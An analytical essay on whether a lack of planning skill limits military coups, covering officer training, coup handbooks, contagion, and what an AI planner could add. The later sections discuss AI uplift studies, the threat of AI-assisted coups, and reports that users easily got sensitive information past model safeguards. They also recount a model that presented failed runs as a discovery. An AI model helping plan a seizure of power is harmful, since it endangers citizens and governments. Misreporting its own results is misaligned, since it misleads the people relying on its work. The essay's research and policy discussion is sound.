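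Counterinsurgency courses increased soldiers' influence over politics, while conventional training stabilised civilian control. This is evidence against the view that trained officers are dangerous because of their planning skill. Conventional warfare takes at least as much planning as counterinsurgency, since commanders have to coordinate large formations and keep them supplied. If general planning ability explained the effect, both kinds of course should have affected civilian control in the same way. Scharpf and Savage instead stress whether the training directed soldiers towards domestic affairs.

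The study cannot rule out that counterinsurgency teaches the skills a coup needs, such as gathering intelligence on fellow citizens and controlling a city with small units, so skill may still matter. It also measures political influence rather than coups, because Scharpf and Savage think researchers have paid too much attention to coups and too little to quieter ways soldiers gain power. An army that can already dictate policy may have less need for a coup, so their result is only indirect evidence about what plotters lack.

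Research on the same school's graduates gives another reason to doubt that operational skill was the main thing they learned there. *The (Unintended?) Effects of US Military Training During the Cold War* (Martin and Romero, 2024) covers 18 Latin American countries from 1949 to 1991. For every 100 additional officers trained over five years, a country's score on a 21-point democracy index was about 0.2 points lower. The decline was gradual, and the study found that graduates did not promote coups immediately after returning home.

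Martin and Romero also studied individual commanders in Argentina and Colombia, and found more forced disappearances in areas under graduates of the school. In Argentina, having such a commander raised the likelihood of a reported disappearance by 33 percentage points. Yet the graduates had no clear advantage in fighting guerrillas. The later version of the paper, Romero and Martin's *Soft Training, Hard Repression*, adds that the school's manuals contained no explicit instructions to target civilians but blurred the line between fighting insurgents and controlling the population. The courses seem to have affected whom officers treated as enemies more than how well they fought. Fighting guerrillas is different from planning a coup, but success at it is one of the few measures of whether the training made anyone better at operations.

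### Military academies and old classmates

Countries also train officers at home, and this may matter more because it reaches far more of them. Böhmelt, Escribà Folch and Pilster's *Pitfalls of Professionalism?* compared countries with and without a military academy between 1950 and 2004. There was at least one coup attempt in 4.8 per cent of the country-years in their data, and an academy raised the estimated yearly risk by about 1.8 percentage points on average across three models. Their controls resembled those of Savage and Caverley.

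Böhmelt and colleagues distinguish military academies, which educate new cadets, from war colleges, which prepare mid-career officers for staff duties, including the planning that a complicated coup would need. Their finding concerns academies, which probably teach less of this skill. They explain the finding by the views that cadets come to share and the friendships they form. Plotters look for people they already trust, because an officer who hears of a plot has strong reasons to report it. The core of the group behind Thailand's 1981 attempt came from a single academy class, and officers from another class led the country's 1991 coup.

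Classmates may also be less willing to fight one another after a coup has begun. A Lebanese officer quoted in the study said that when the army split in 1989 and 1990, men who had graduated in the same year could not shoot at each other. Such ties would help officers predict what their colleagues will do, the central problem in Singh's theory.

Böhmelt and colleagues reasoned that cadets need years to reach a rank from which they can lead a coup. Becoming a battalion commander takes at least 15 years. They therefore tested whether having a military academy predicted coup attempts one to twenty years later, and found that it did at every interval. The odds of an attempt were about twice as high for countries that had an academy one year earlier and 3.6 times as high for those that had one nineteen years earlier. The pattern fits lasting friendships among officers better than tactical lessons,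 which they would have half forgotten. But academies seldom close, so most countries that had one nineteen years earlier also had one a year earlier, and the tests overlap heavily.

Böhmelt and colleagues acknowledge that academies are not randomly distributed. States with strong armies are more likely to found them, and a strong army may be more inclined to intervene in politics anyway. The claim that the danger is confined to non-democracies is also weaker than it looks, because the coefficient for democracies was slightly larger than those for other regimes. It was not statistically significant, but the sample contained only 32 attempts in democracies, which made the estimate imprecise. The study's appendix offers preliminary evidence that academies also make attempts more likely to succeed, which could come from either better skills or closer ties.

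Better training might even prevent some coups. Böhmelt and colleagues cite James Quinlivan, who studied how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Syria and Iraq protected themselves. He argued that technically skilled officers see more clearly what could go wrong. They also depend on detailed plans and coordination, which give the security services more to discover. On this view, greater planning skill could reduce the number of attempts while improving those that remain, and a simple count of coups would not show the improvement.

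### What foreign sponsors can add

*International conspiracies* (Bennett 2025), a doctoral thesis based on declassified American records, argues that foreign intelligence services cannot bring about coups almost anywhere they choose, even though they can supply as much planning expertise as plotters could use. This suggests that expertise is not the main thing plotters lack. A sponsor needs officers in the target country who are already willing to act, and their number depends on local conditions that outsiders can do little to change. During an attempt, the sponsor helps mainly through covert propaganda and protests that convince the army that the coup is certain to succeed. Bennett therefore expects foreign-sponsored coups to be rare, contrary to the popular belief that intelligence agencies can easily start them. American records may be a poor guide to other sponsors, and they cannot show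 how much a good plan would have helped in countries where the sponsor found nobody to carry it out.

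## Have published coup handbooks made coups more common?

Books on how to stage a coup have been on open sale for decades, whereas military courses reach only selected officers. If a lack of the knowledge in these books had been holding plotters back, publishing it should have increased coup attempts or their success rate. Neither clearly rose, so plotters were probably not short of this knowledge. The absence of a clear rise is the weakest part of this argument, because many other things that affect coups changed in the same years.

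### The books and how far they spread

Writing on the subject is much older than the modern coup. An English translation of Naudé's book on the "master strokes" of princes came out in 1711. In the nineteenth century the French revolutionary Auguste Blanqui wrote detailed instructions for revolution, though the historian Walter Laqueur, in a 1978 foreword to Luttwak's handbook, remarks that Blanqui was not very successful. Malaparte's book appeared in 1931, and the 1964 French paperback, *Technique du Coup d'Etat*, was its sixth edition. Luttwak's handbook was published in London in 1968 and in the United States in 1969. Gregor Ferguson published *Coup d'État: A Practical Manual* in 1987.

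Luttwak's book spread furthest. Time's *How to Seize a Country*, a report on the first American edition, noted that French, Dutch and Italian translations already existed and predicted that the book could become an underground bestseller in coup-prone countries from Peru to Syria. By 2016, Luttwak counted 7 editions in English and 19 in other languages, from Arabic to Russian. The Forward's *The Operator*, a profile written about 40 years after publication, gives 14 languages, and the publisher's text for the 2016 edition gives 16. These figures may be consistent, since one language can have several editions, but they don't measure how many army officers read the book.

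In his original preface, Luttwak compared the handbook to a cookery book that any enthusiastic lay person with the right ingredients could follow. He answered the worry that it might cause upheaval by noting that coups were already common, and joked that teaching more people to carry them out would be a step towards "the democratization of the coup". In 2016 he wrote that he had never meant it as a real do-it-yourself manual and had wanted to explain the politics of poor, newly independent states.

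Luttwak based the book largely on past coups. Kirkus Reviews noted in 1969 that he took his illustrations from more than 300 attempts in 70 countries since 1945. Powell and Thyne later used Luttwak's and Ferguson's lists of coups as sources for their own dataset. Officers in coup-prone countries could have learned much of the same material from newspapers or older colleagues. The handbook may therefore have added little to what they knew, which would explain why it had no visible effect. That would also make its publication a weaker test of what would happen if plotters' knowledge increased greatly.

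### Attempts before and after 1968

Luttwak lists three hundred coup attempts between 1945 and 1968, or about 13 a year. For the 1970s, the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* gives around a dozen a year, of which roughly half succeeded. On these figures, attempts did not increase in the handbook's first decade. However, the two numbers come from different lists, and Powell and Thyne could not verify some of Luttwak's entries, so the earlier figure may be too high.

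Other figures are consistent with a modest increase. *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Singh 2022) gives an average of nine attempts a year during the Cold War. If the 1970s had twelve a year, the other three decades between 1950 and 1989 averaged about eight. But the number of countries in which a coup could happen also grew, with United Nations membership rising from 99 in 1960 to 152 in 1979. If the yearly risk had stayed at eight attempts per hundred countries, this growth alone would have raised attempts from about eight a year to about twelve.

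After the Cold War, coup attempts fell to an average of 3.7 a year, according to Singh, although Luttwak's book stayed in print. Latin America, the Middle East and Asia now go several years at a time without an attempt. The success rate did not rise in the 1970s either. About half of the attempts in that decade succeeded, the same as the average since 1950.

### Why the comparison is weak

The later decline does not show that the handbooks had no effect, because other changes were making coups less attractive. Between 1975 and 1989, fewer than 30 per cent of coups drew any condemnation from Western governments or the international organisations they dominated, but Singh reports that every coup between 2005 and 2009 did. Condemnation often came with cuts in aid, which poor countries could not easily afford, and he cites statistical evidence that the threat of sanctions contributed to the decline.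 Many countries also became richer, and governments got better at protecting themselves. If the handbooks had meanwhile increased attempts by a fifth, the average after the Cold War would have been 3.7 a year instead of 3.1, a difference nobody could have detected.

Luttwak thinks he left out a major influence on the number of coups. In 2016 he said corruption triggers many of them, because a colonel who becomes president gains little from the salary but can make a fortune from control over state contracts and the national bank. If the presidency became more or less lucrative after 1968, the number of attempts would have changed even if nobody had read his book.

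There is also no control group of similar countries that the books did not reach. The translations might provide one. Researchers could compare countries' coup rates before and after an edition appeared in a language their officers read, using countries without an edition to estimate what would have happened anyway. This comparison would be imperfect because many officers read English or French, and publishers may have commissioned translations where coups were already in the news.

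Chance also makes a moderate effect hard to detect. Suppose the true rate before publication was nine attempts a year, nothing else changed, and attempts were independent of each other. The rate would have to rise by about 46 per cent, to 13 a year, for a researcher comparing the ten years before publication with the ten years after to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The yearly record is therefore good evidence against a large effect in the first decade or so, but weak evidence against a small one.

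### General Oufkir's copy

The best-known story about a plotter using Luttwak's handbook concerns General Mohammad Oufkir, Morocco's defence minister and the most powerful man in the country after King Hassan II. On 16 August 1972, four Moroccan fighter jets fired on the king's Boeing 727 as it returned from France. The plane landed safely at Rabat, where air force jets attacked again, killing eight people and injuring forty. The king was unhurt. Oufkir, who had reportedly ordered the attack, died of gunshot wounds later that day. According to Luttwak, searchers found a heavily annotated, blood-spattered copy of the French edition on the desk in Oufkir's study.

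Luttwak calls this firm evidence that Oufkir used the book, but he does not name anyone who saw the copy or cite any record of the search. The Spectator gave a different version in a 2023 profile of Luttwak, dating the coup attempt to 1971 and repeating a rumour that the book was on Oufkir's corpse. It also said the rumour made the book a worldwide success, although three translations had appeared by 1969.

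The blood on the desk in the study is hard to explain. An encyclopedia entry, *Mohamed Oufkir*, places his death at Skhirat, on the coast outside Rabat. Executed Today's *1972* quotes a writer who heard later that a military ambulance took the body to Oufkir's house that night and left it on a playroom floor, until someone decided this was a mistake and had it removed. If so, there may well have been blood in the house, but not obviously on the desk.

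Oufkir may still have owned the book. A French edition was available in time, and he had good reason to read it whether or not he was plotting, because he was in charge of the kingdom's security and the king had survived a coup attempt the year before. Notes in the margins could have been a minister's attempt to find and fix weaknesses in the king's protection.

The idea for the attack may also have come from somewhere else. Time's *The Almost Perfect Regicide* reports King Hassan's recollection that Oufkir had once suggested sending an F-5, the same type of jet, to destroy the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi's plane, and that the king had forbidden it. The king had a strong motive to make Oufkir look reckless, but if the story is true, Oufkir was already thinking about such an attack before he turned on the king. Shooting down a ruler's plane also has little in common with the coup that Luttwak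 describes, in which plotters turn part of the state against its leaders. A handbook also would not have improved the pilots' aim, which was remarkably poor by Luttwak's own account.

Luttwak adds that the book's use in two successive coups in the Philippines "has been documented", but he gives no dates or sources. Even if all three stories are true, they show only that some plotters read the book. Showing that it increased the number of coups would require evidence that these men would not have acted without it.

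### Governments read the same books

Luttwak writes that security officials in more than one country told him his book had influenced their precautions against coups. His publisher makes a similar claim, and both have an interest in the book's reputation. But it would be odd if officials whose job was to prevent coups had ignored it. The French defence ministry's library catalogue lists Malaparte's book and the 1996 French edition of Luttwak's, *Coup d'état, mode d'emploi*, although it doesn't show who borrowed them.

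In July 2003, at least 300 junior officers and soldiers staged a mutiny at a hotel and apartment complex in Manila's business district. President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo then told her defence secretary to set up a course on coups, conspiracies and their consequences in every military school, according to the security analyst Rommel Banlaoi. She evidently expected that teaching officers about coups would make them less likely to attempt one, and did not think their ignorance was protecting her government.

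If plotters and governments learn from the same source, their gains can cancel out. Syria had nine coup attempts between 1949 and 1969, eight of them successful. Hafez al-Assad seized power in 1970, and in 2016 Luttwak still described that coup as the country's last successful one. By then the regime had five competing intelligence services that spied on its own officers and officials. Plotters in Syria could still buy Luttwak's book, but approaching another officer had become far riskier. Hafez al-Assad did not need a handbook to see the danger, since he had been a plotter himself.

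Governments do not always act on what they know, because precautions against coups make an army less effective. Luttwak gives the example of South Korea, which merged the separate security agencies of its army, navy and air force in 1977, at the urging of the United States, to improve its defences against North Korean commandos. When an assassin killed President Park Chung Hee two years later, the merged agency's commander, Chun Doo Hwan, used it to take power. Chun's main advantage was that he commanded the only agency that could have stopped him, and Luttwak argues that he could not have taken power if the three agencies had remained rivals. General knowledge about the danger had been publicly available for nine years before the merger but had not prevented it.

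### Do plotters copy one another?

Plotters can learn from other coups as well as from books. Between February 2021 and February 2022 there were six successful coups and three failed attempts, in eight countries. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned of an "epidemic". If plotters had been copying techniques from abroad, that would suggest they had lacked those techniques before.

Singh argues that the cluster was a coincidence rather than contagion, with countries already prone to coups happening to have attempts at about the same time. All eight were among the countries with the most attempts since 1950. Sudan had seen sixteen since independence in 1956, and Burkina Faso nine. Singh argues that would-be plotters there could find guidance in their own country's history and had no need to look abroad. West African officers who had plotted coups told him that they knew about coups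 elsewhere but had not considered them relevant to their own decisions.

Singh has also explained why such testimony needs care. In an interview, Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he recalled plotters who convincingly blamed their coup on an elected leader's undemocratic behaviour. He would then find out that they had started plotting, or at least considering it, years before that behaviour. Officers who misreport why they acted might also misreport what influenced them. Their delay is still informative, because they already had the idea of a coup and seem to have been waiting for an opportunity or a justification.

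Statistical studies disagree about whether coups spread from one country to another. Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious?* (2021), by Jonathan Powell and Salah Ben Hammou, cites a 1975 study that found contagion worldwide, one that found it in Africa, and one covering 106 years in Latin America that found that a coup made others in neighbouring countries less likely. Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018), in *Are coups really contagious?*, argue that earlier methods could not tell real spread from clustering or from shocks that hit several countries at once, such as a fall in export prices. They ran nearly 1.2 million statistical models with different combinations of controls to test whether a link held regardless of which controls they chose. They found no evidence that coups spread, although protests and strikes do.

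Powell and Ben Hammou reply that such tests usually look only a few years ahead. Egypt's Free Officers overthrew the monarchy in 1952, and their example probably inspired coups in Iraq six years later, in Yemen after ten years and in Libya after seventeen. Plotters may wait to see whether a coup turns out well before they imitate it. The objection is reasonable, but a theory that allows a seventeen-year delay is very hard to test, because almost any coup will have an earlier one to copy.

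The African coups since 2020 have kept the dispute going. The Conversation's *Coup contagion?* (2025), also by Ben Hammou, counts eleven successes and five failures on the continent up to December 2025, a success rate of 69 per cent. If each attempt had an even chance, though, at least eleven of sixteen would succeed about one time in ten. Madagascar, where soldiers ousted the president in October 2025, fits Singh's explanation, since that president had first come to power by force in 2009. Benin fits it less well, because it had gone about half a century without a successful coup when soldiers announced a takeover on state television in December 2025, days after a coup succeeded in Guinea-Bissau.

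According to Good Authority, the 2021 coup plotters were probably not learning tactics from one another, but they may have learned that other countries would do little to punish them. Sudan's military leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, could have noticed that Egypt's army faced no serious punishment for overthrowing an elected president in 2013. Seeing others go unpunished affects whether a coup looks worthwhile without making anyone better at carrying it out.

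Plotters have also adapted to foreign opinion fairly quickly without a manual. Singh reports that successful coup leaders since the Cold War have been three times as likely as earlier ones to deny that their action was a coup, and twice as likely to justify it in democratic terms. Powell and Ben Hammou cite evidence that governments make more arrests for alleged coup plotting after an attempt in a neighbouring country. These arrests could hide some copying, because they might stop a plot inspired by a foreign coup before it became an attempt.

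### What a reader still has to work out

The soldiers who rebelled in Niger in August 2026 already had a domestic example in General Tchiani's coup of 2023, so they did not need a foreign one. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) describes them as young soldiers. They did not command the presidential guard, as Tchiani had, so they could not repeat his coup however well they understood it. They needed a plan suited to the forces they had, and possibly no plan would have been good enough.

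Luttwak's handbook could not have supplied a plan for a particular army and capital. Some of its worked examples concern an imaginary "Country X", and a reader has to adapt them to a real army. The long availability of such books is good evidence that general knowledge of coups is not scarce, but much weaker evidence that plotters can turn that knowledge into a specific plan. That ability could have been rare among plotters in 1968 and could still be rare today, in which case the handbook's sales would have had little effect on the number of coups.

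## What could an AI planner add that a handbook cannot?

An AI system can do much of the work that Luttwak left to his readers. An officer can describe his army to an AI model, which can prompt him for missing details, propose a plan and revise it when something changes. The handbooks' lack of visible effect is therefore weak evidence about what effect AI would have.

Suppose good advice depends on ten yes-or-no facts about a country, such as whether the presidential guard answers to the army. These facts can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and no author could write a chapter for each. An AI system only has to address the combination its user describes, although the user may describe it wrongly.

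Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance from using an AI system. Safety researchers mostly use the word when asking whether that improvement creates a danger, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). There seem to be no published measurements of uplift in planning coups, and it is hard to imagine an ethical experiment that could measure it. The nearest evidence comes from other difficult tasks.

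### Why manuals do not make experts

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice and written instructions do not convey. A cyclist knows how to balance but could not teach it in a letter. Similarly, an experienced staff officer may sense that an order will confuse the unit receiving it, or that a colonel who has said yes is looking for a way out.

In *Beyond the Internet*, a study of Islamist terrorists, Kenney (2010) drew a similar distinction between abstract technical knowledge (*techne*) and the practical knowledge that comes with experience (*mētis*). He challenged the common assumption that online material let terrorists prepare attacks without training camps or practical experience. Manuals spread technical knowledge easily, but a person who has read them may still be unable to do what they describe.

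The parallel with coups is only partial. Many terrorist recruits are civilians, whereas army plotters are trained soldiers who already know how to move a unit. They lack practice at coups, which hardly anyone gets, and a feel for how particular colleagues will behave under pressure. Kenney was also writing about material that could not answer readers' questions. An AI system can answer a follow-up question or look at a photograph of a failed attempt and suggest what went wrong, which is part of what a teacher does. Researchers have now tested how much this helps.

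### What happened when novices used AI

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience five practical biology tasks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked.

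The main measure was whether a participant completed a sequence of three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without, so they overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them.

AI did seem to help people get further. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a task that involved keeping cells alive, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished the core sequence, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a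 doubling of the odds. A useful improvement is therefore still possible, but a huge one is unlikely. The developers' safety filters were switched off, so refusals probably explain little of the result.

The AI group requested its first laboratory materials sooner than the other group, but its requests were correct about as often. The models frequently suggested the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone work shows things that text does not. Plotters who relied on AI might similarly finish a plan sooner but describe their army no more accurately.

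Novices gained far more on tasks they could do on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology questions and programming problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts without AI on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, though the experts had at most half an hour per question. The study was only partly randomised, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

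These results show that a model's test scores can be misleading. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. People in the laboratory trial could use o3, but almost none finished the core tasks.

Planning a coup is mostly desk work, so the screen-based study is probably the better guide to how much AI would improve the plan. Carrying out the plan is more like the laboratory study. Both studies may overstate how much AI would help plotters, because the researchers chose problems with known answers. The laboratory also supplied everything the participants needed, whereas plotters have to find their own troops and allies. But the studies may also understate AI's help, because a trained officer can recognise bad military advice more easily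 than a beginner can recognise bad advice about cells, and today's models are much better than those of mid-2025.

A board game experiment suggests that people who perform better with AI help may not keep that advantage without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people who played with AI help finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for 100 people who played without it. In rounds where nobody had help, the AI group's advantage was a quarter of a disc, which could easily be chance. A plotter with an AI-written plan might likewise struggle to repair it when a unit failed to arrive. He could consult the AI again, but he would have to tell it what was happening, and few people know that in the first hours of a coup.

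Even a large uplift in skill may have a much smaller effect on the final outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey that accompanied the laboratory trial. The forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to only double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, presumably because other obstacles would remain. These are guesses about a different danger, but the same reasoning applies to whether planning expertise is a binding constraint on coup attempts.

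### AI judgement in late 2026

Every plan depends on predictions about what other people will do, and AI systems have become very good at prediction. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead had fallen to 0.26 points by the summer of 2026, far too small to distinguish from chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked people and bots together.

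In a separate comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also finds that AI has likely matched people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Good Judgment, a company that employs such people, disputes the finding in *Not So Fast*. It argues that an AI that tracks market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, while the company's forecasters correctly ignored some dramatic news. It admits that its evidence from client work is a small sample. It also cites the large lead that professionals used to have on Metaculus, but that lead has since disappeared.

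Forecasting contests need questions whose outcomes everyone can check, and there is usually public evidence about those outcomes beforehand. There is hardly any public evidence about whether a particular colonel will obey a particular order. Planning also requires someone to turn probabilities into orders that people can follow.

Tests on real office work give some evidence of what an AI planner could add. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that staff do at Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

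*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an October test of slightly older models, in which the two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the standard on average. The models did well on clearly defined work such as coding but worse on work that required judgement. They could suggest promising lines of research but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. A coup planner who misread missing information in the same way might treat an officer's silence as consent.

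But a plan that Epoch would send back for revision might still be better than anything a group of lieutenants planning a coup could write. The models are also improving, so weak judgement may not limit AI planners for long. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

### Planning without feedback

AI systems have improved most where they can try something, see the result and try again. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. There was less progress in a test that Epoch AI based on the card game Earthborne Rangers. Models from mid-2026 scored higher than those from a year earlier because they started from a better level, but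 they were no better at learning during play. That finding may already be out of date, since by November ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out.

A coup provides almost none of the feedback that these games do. While the preparations stay secret, the officers who matter cannot react to them, so the plotters learn little about whether the plan would work. Once the coup begins, the reactions come all at once, and plotters who fail seldom get a second attempt. Only nine of the 153 participants in the laboratory trial completed the core sequence, even though they had unlimited attempts and, for some tasks, got test results within a day.

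There have been too few coups to show whether a moderately better plan improves the odds of success, and records of the plotters' actual plans seldom survive. An AI system could practise on simulated coups instead of learning from past ones, but whoever built the simulation would have to decide how its officers respond to events. If those assumptions were wrong, the AI would learn to plan for officers who behave differently from real ones.

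A lack of feedback also makes it harder to notice when the AI is wrong. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, warn that leaders who consult AI about going to war may show automation bias, the tendency to trust and follow whatever a computer produces. They also argue that language models only imitate judgement by predicting the next symbol. The forecasting results suggest that the models' answers can be useful even so, but people can trust a useful adviser too much. In the laboratory trial, people with AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping, perhaps because failed experiments exposed its mistakes. Plotters might not discover a mistake until the coup had started.

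### What reasoning can and cannot supply

Much of a staff officer's work is reasoning from information already collected. He works out which actions depend on which, notices when two orders conflict, lists what could go wrong and prepares alternatives. AI can already do some of this, and there is no obvious reason it could not eventually do all of it. A plotter could also get such help without recruiting a human planner, who might inform on him.

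Facts about individual officers are harder to get. Suppose a coup will fail unless three commanders all stand aside, and that the public evidence gives each a 60 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. An excellent forecaster would then put the chance that all three stand aside at

0.6³ ≈ 22 per cent.

Even if this forecast is exactly right, a plotter who acts on it will usually fail. If he knew what each commander would do, he could launch only when all three were going to stand aside. That improvement would come entirely from information. Better reasoning could correct the 60 per cent estimate if it were wrong, but it could not turn an accurate estimate into certainty.

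Most of the missing information is in the commanders' heads. Plotters who sound them out risk being reported, and a cautious officer might lie. An AI system could perhaps infer more than a person could from an officer's messages, debts and friendships, but the security services have far more of this information than plotters do. Some of the missing information does not exist yet. If Singh is right that officers back whichever side they expect to win, a commander may not know what he will do until he sees what his colleagues are doing.

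Trust also depends partly on past experience of a person, which is why plotters turn to classmates and old comrades. AI could help a plotter word his approach to a stranger, but the stranger would still have no such experience of him.

Command authority comes from an officer's post and from his soldiers' habit of obeying him. Lamin Sanneh's 2014 coup attempt in the Gambia shows how little a plan can do without it. An AI system could have improved his six-page strategy, but that would not have given him any soldiers. It could make up for the lack of soldiers only by going beyond planning, either doing their work itself or changing what other officers believed.

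A better plan could make some people more willing to risk death. In the earlier example, an officer joined only if he thought the coup had more than a 58 per cent chance of success. If a better plan raised his estimate from 50 to 60 per cent, he would join. But he would have to see the plan and believe in it, and showing it to him would expose the plotters before they knew his answer. A better plan would not persuade an officer who would refuse at any odds, out of fear or principle.

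### Rules against helping with coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, recommends that AI developers establish rules to prevent their systems from assisting with coups. It recommends including these rules in model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave, and in government contracts. The report lists strategic planning among the abilities that could help someone seize power, along with weapons development, persuasion and hacking. But it is mainly concerned with a few officials or executives who have sole access to systems far better than any human expert. A cheap planner that anyone can use is a different and probably smaller danger, since the government can use it too.

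Meta's rules for its Llama models forbid using them to help plan activities related to "military, warfare", which on a plain reading would cover a coup by the army. Erskine and Miller point out that Meta still made the models available to American defence agencies through partners with looser policies. One partner, Scale AI, advertised its version for "planning military or intelligence operations". OpenAI dropped its general ban on military and warfare uses in January 2024 but kept its ban on developing or using weapons. Google removed several similar commitments from its principles in February 2025.

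These changes mean that more officers will have AI planning tools as part of their ordinary work, though none of them gives anyone permission to stage a coup. A rule that allows military planning but forbids planning coups is hard to apply, because armies have lawful reasons to plan the defence of a capital, and such a plan has much in common with one for seizing it.

It is also unclear how well any such rule would work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information from AI models despite the safeguards. Developers have even less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best of these are about six or seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. If the gap in planning is similar, restrictions on closed models would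 delay access to a given level of skill by less than a year.

These rules affect who can get AI planning help. If plotters were short of planning skill, the rules would matter a great deal, because a rule that worked perfectly would keep AI from easing the shortage. If plotters already have as much skill as they can use, even a perfect rule would prevent very few coups.

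## Would cheap planning make coups more frequent, more successful or neither?

A better plan can help a coup attempt succeed, but it can also lead plotters to launch an attempt they would otherwise have dropped. If plotters respond mainly by launching more attempts, easy access to AI planning would make coups more frequent while the success rate stayed near one half. In countries where too few officers would ever join the plotters, it would probably change neither the frequency of coups nor their success rate.

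### When a coup looks worth the risk

In *When Coups Win*, Capozza argues that plotters wait, then move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging. If so, the success rate of coups depends on what plotters stand to gain and lose, and is a poor measure of the strength of the governments they attack. Similarly, mountaineers who set out only when the forecast is good may reach the top of a dangerous mountain as often as an easy one, though they will set out less often. Because of this selection effect, attempted coups are not a fair sample of all plots.

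Let G be what plotters gain if the coup succeeds and L what they lose if it fails, both compared with doing nothing. If the chance of success is p, a coup is worth launching when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

p > L / (G + L).

The threshold is 50 per cent when the gain from success equals the loss from failure, and 75 per cent when the loss is three times the gain. Baker and colleagues use the same expression for a person deciding whether to join a coup.

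Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016) use Gary Becker's economic theory of crime to make a similar comparison in *When to Expect a Coup d'État?* They expect a larger gain where the state controls valuable resources, where a new government could reverse policies that have hurt the army, and where the country does not depend on foreign governments that might object. They expect a larger loss under repressive rulers, who are more likely to torture or execute people who fail.

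Nobody can measure G and L precisely, so Zhu Qi treats them as roughly equal in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (2024), which gives a threshold of 50 per cent, and points out that 49.9 per cent of attempts since 1950 have succeeded. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because if plotters launched every plot with a better than even chance, some of those plots would have excellent chances and well over half of all attempts would succeed. A success rate of one half fits the threshold only if plotters move as soon as they reach it, as Capozza says, or if they tend to overrate their chances.

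The punishment for failure is also usually less severe than hanging. In an article republished by Talking Points Memo (2025), political scientists who have tracked the fates of hundreds of coup leaders write that most leaders of failed coups survive. They cite an estimate that 40 per cent of conspirators receive fairly light punishment, and many are only demoted or purged. Suppose a plotter loses 10 from a severe punishment, loses 2 from a light one and gains 6 from success. If 40 per cent of failed plotters are punished lightly and the rest severely, the average loss is 6.8 and the threshold chance of success is 53 per cent. If all of them were punished severely, the threshold would be 63 per cent.

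Different thresholds could explain why coups from above succeed much more often than coups from below. If plotters act exactly at their threshold, a success rate of 76.4 per cent implies that elite plotters would lose about 3.2 times as much from failure as they would gain from success. A rate of 29 per cent implies that plotters from below would gain about 2.4 times as much from success as they would lose from failure. Both are plausible, since a defence minister already has much of what a coup could give him, while a captain has almost none. This explanation doesn't require a difference in skill, but the gap could also arise because senior officers have more allies.

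### How well plotters' choices explain the record

The success rate of coups has varied from year to year, although Capozza says it has barely changed even as the number of attempts has fallen sharply. An analysis quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Coups are less frequent these days, but more likely to succeed* (2016) found an average success rate of 48 per cent, with peaks around 1970 and 1980, a decline until the turn of the century, and then 12 successes in 18 attempts from 2003. If every attempt had an even chance, at least 12 of 18 would succeed about 12 per cent of the time, so the last rise may be due to chance.

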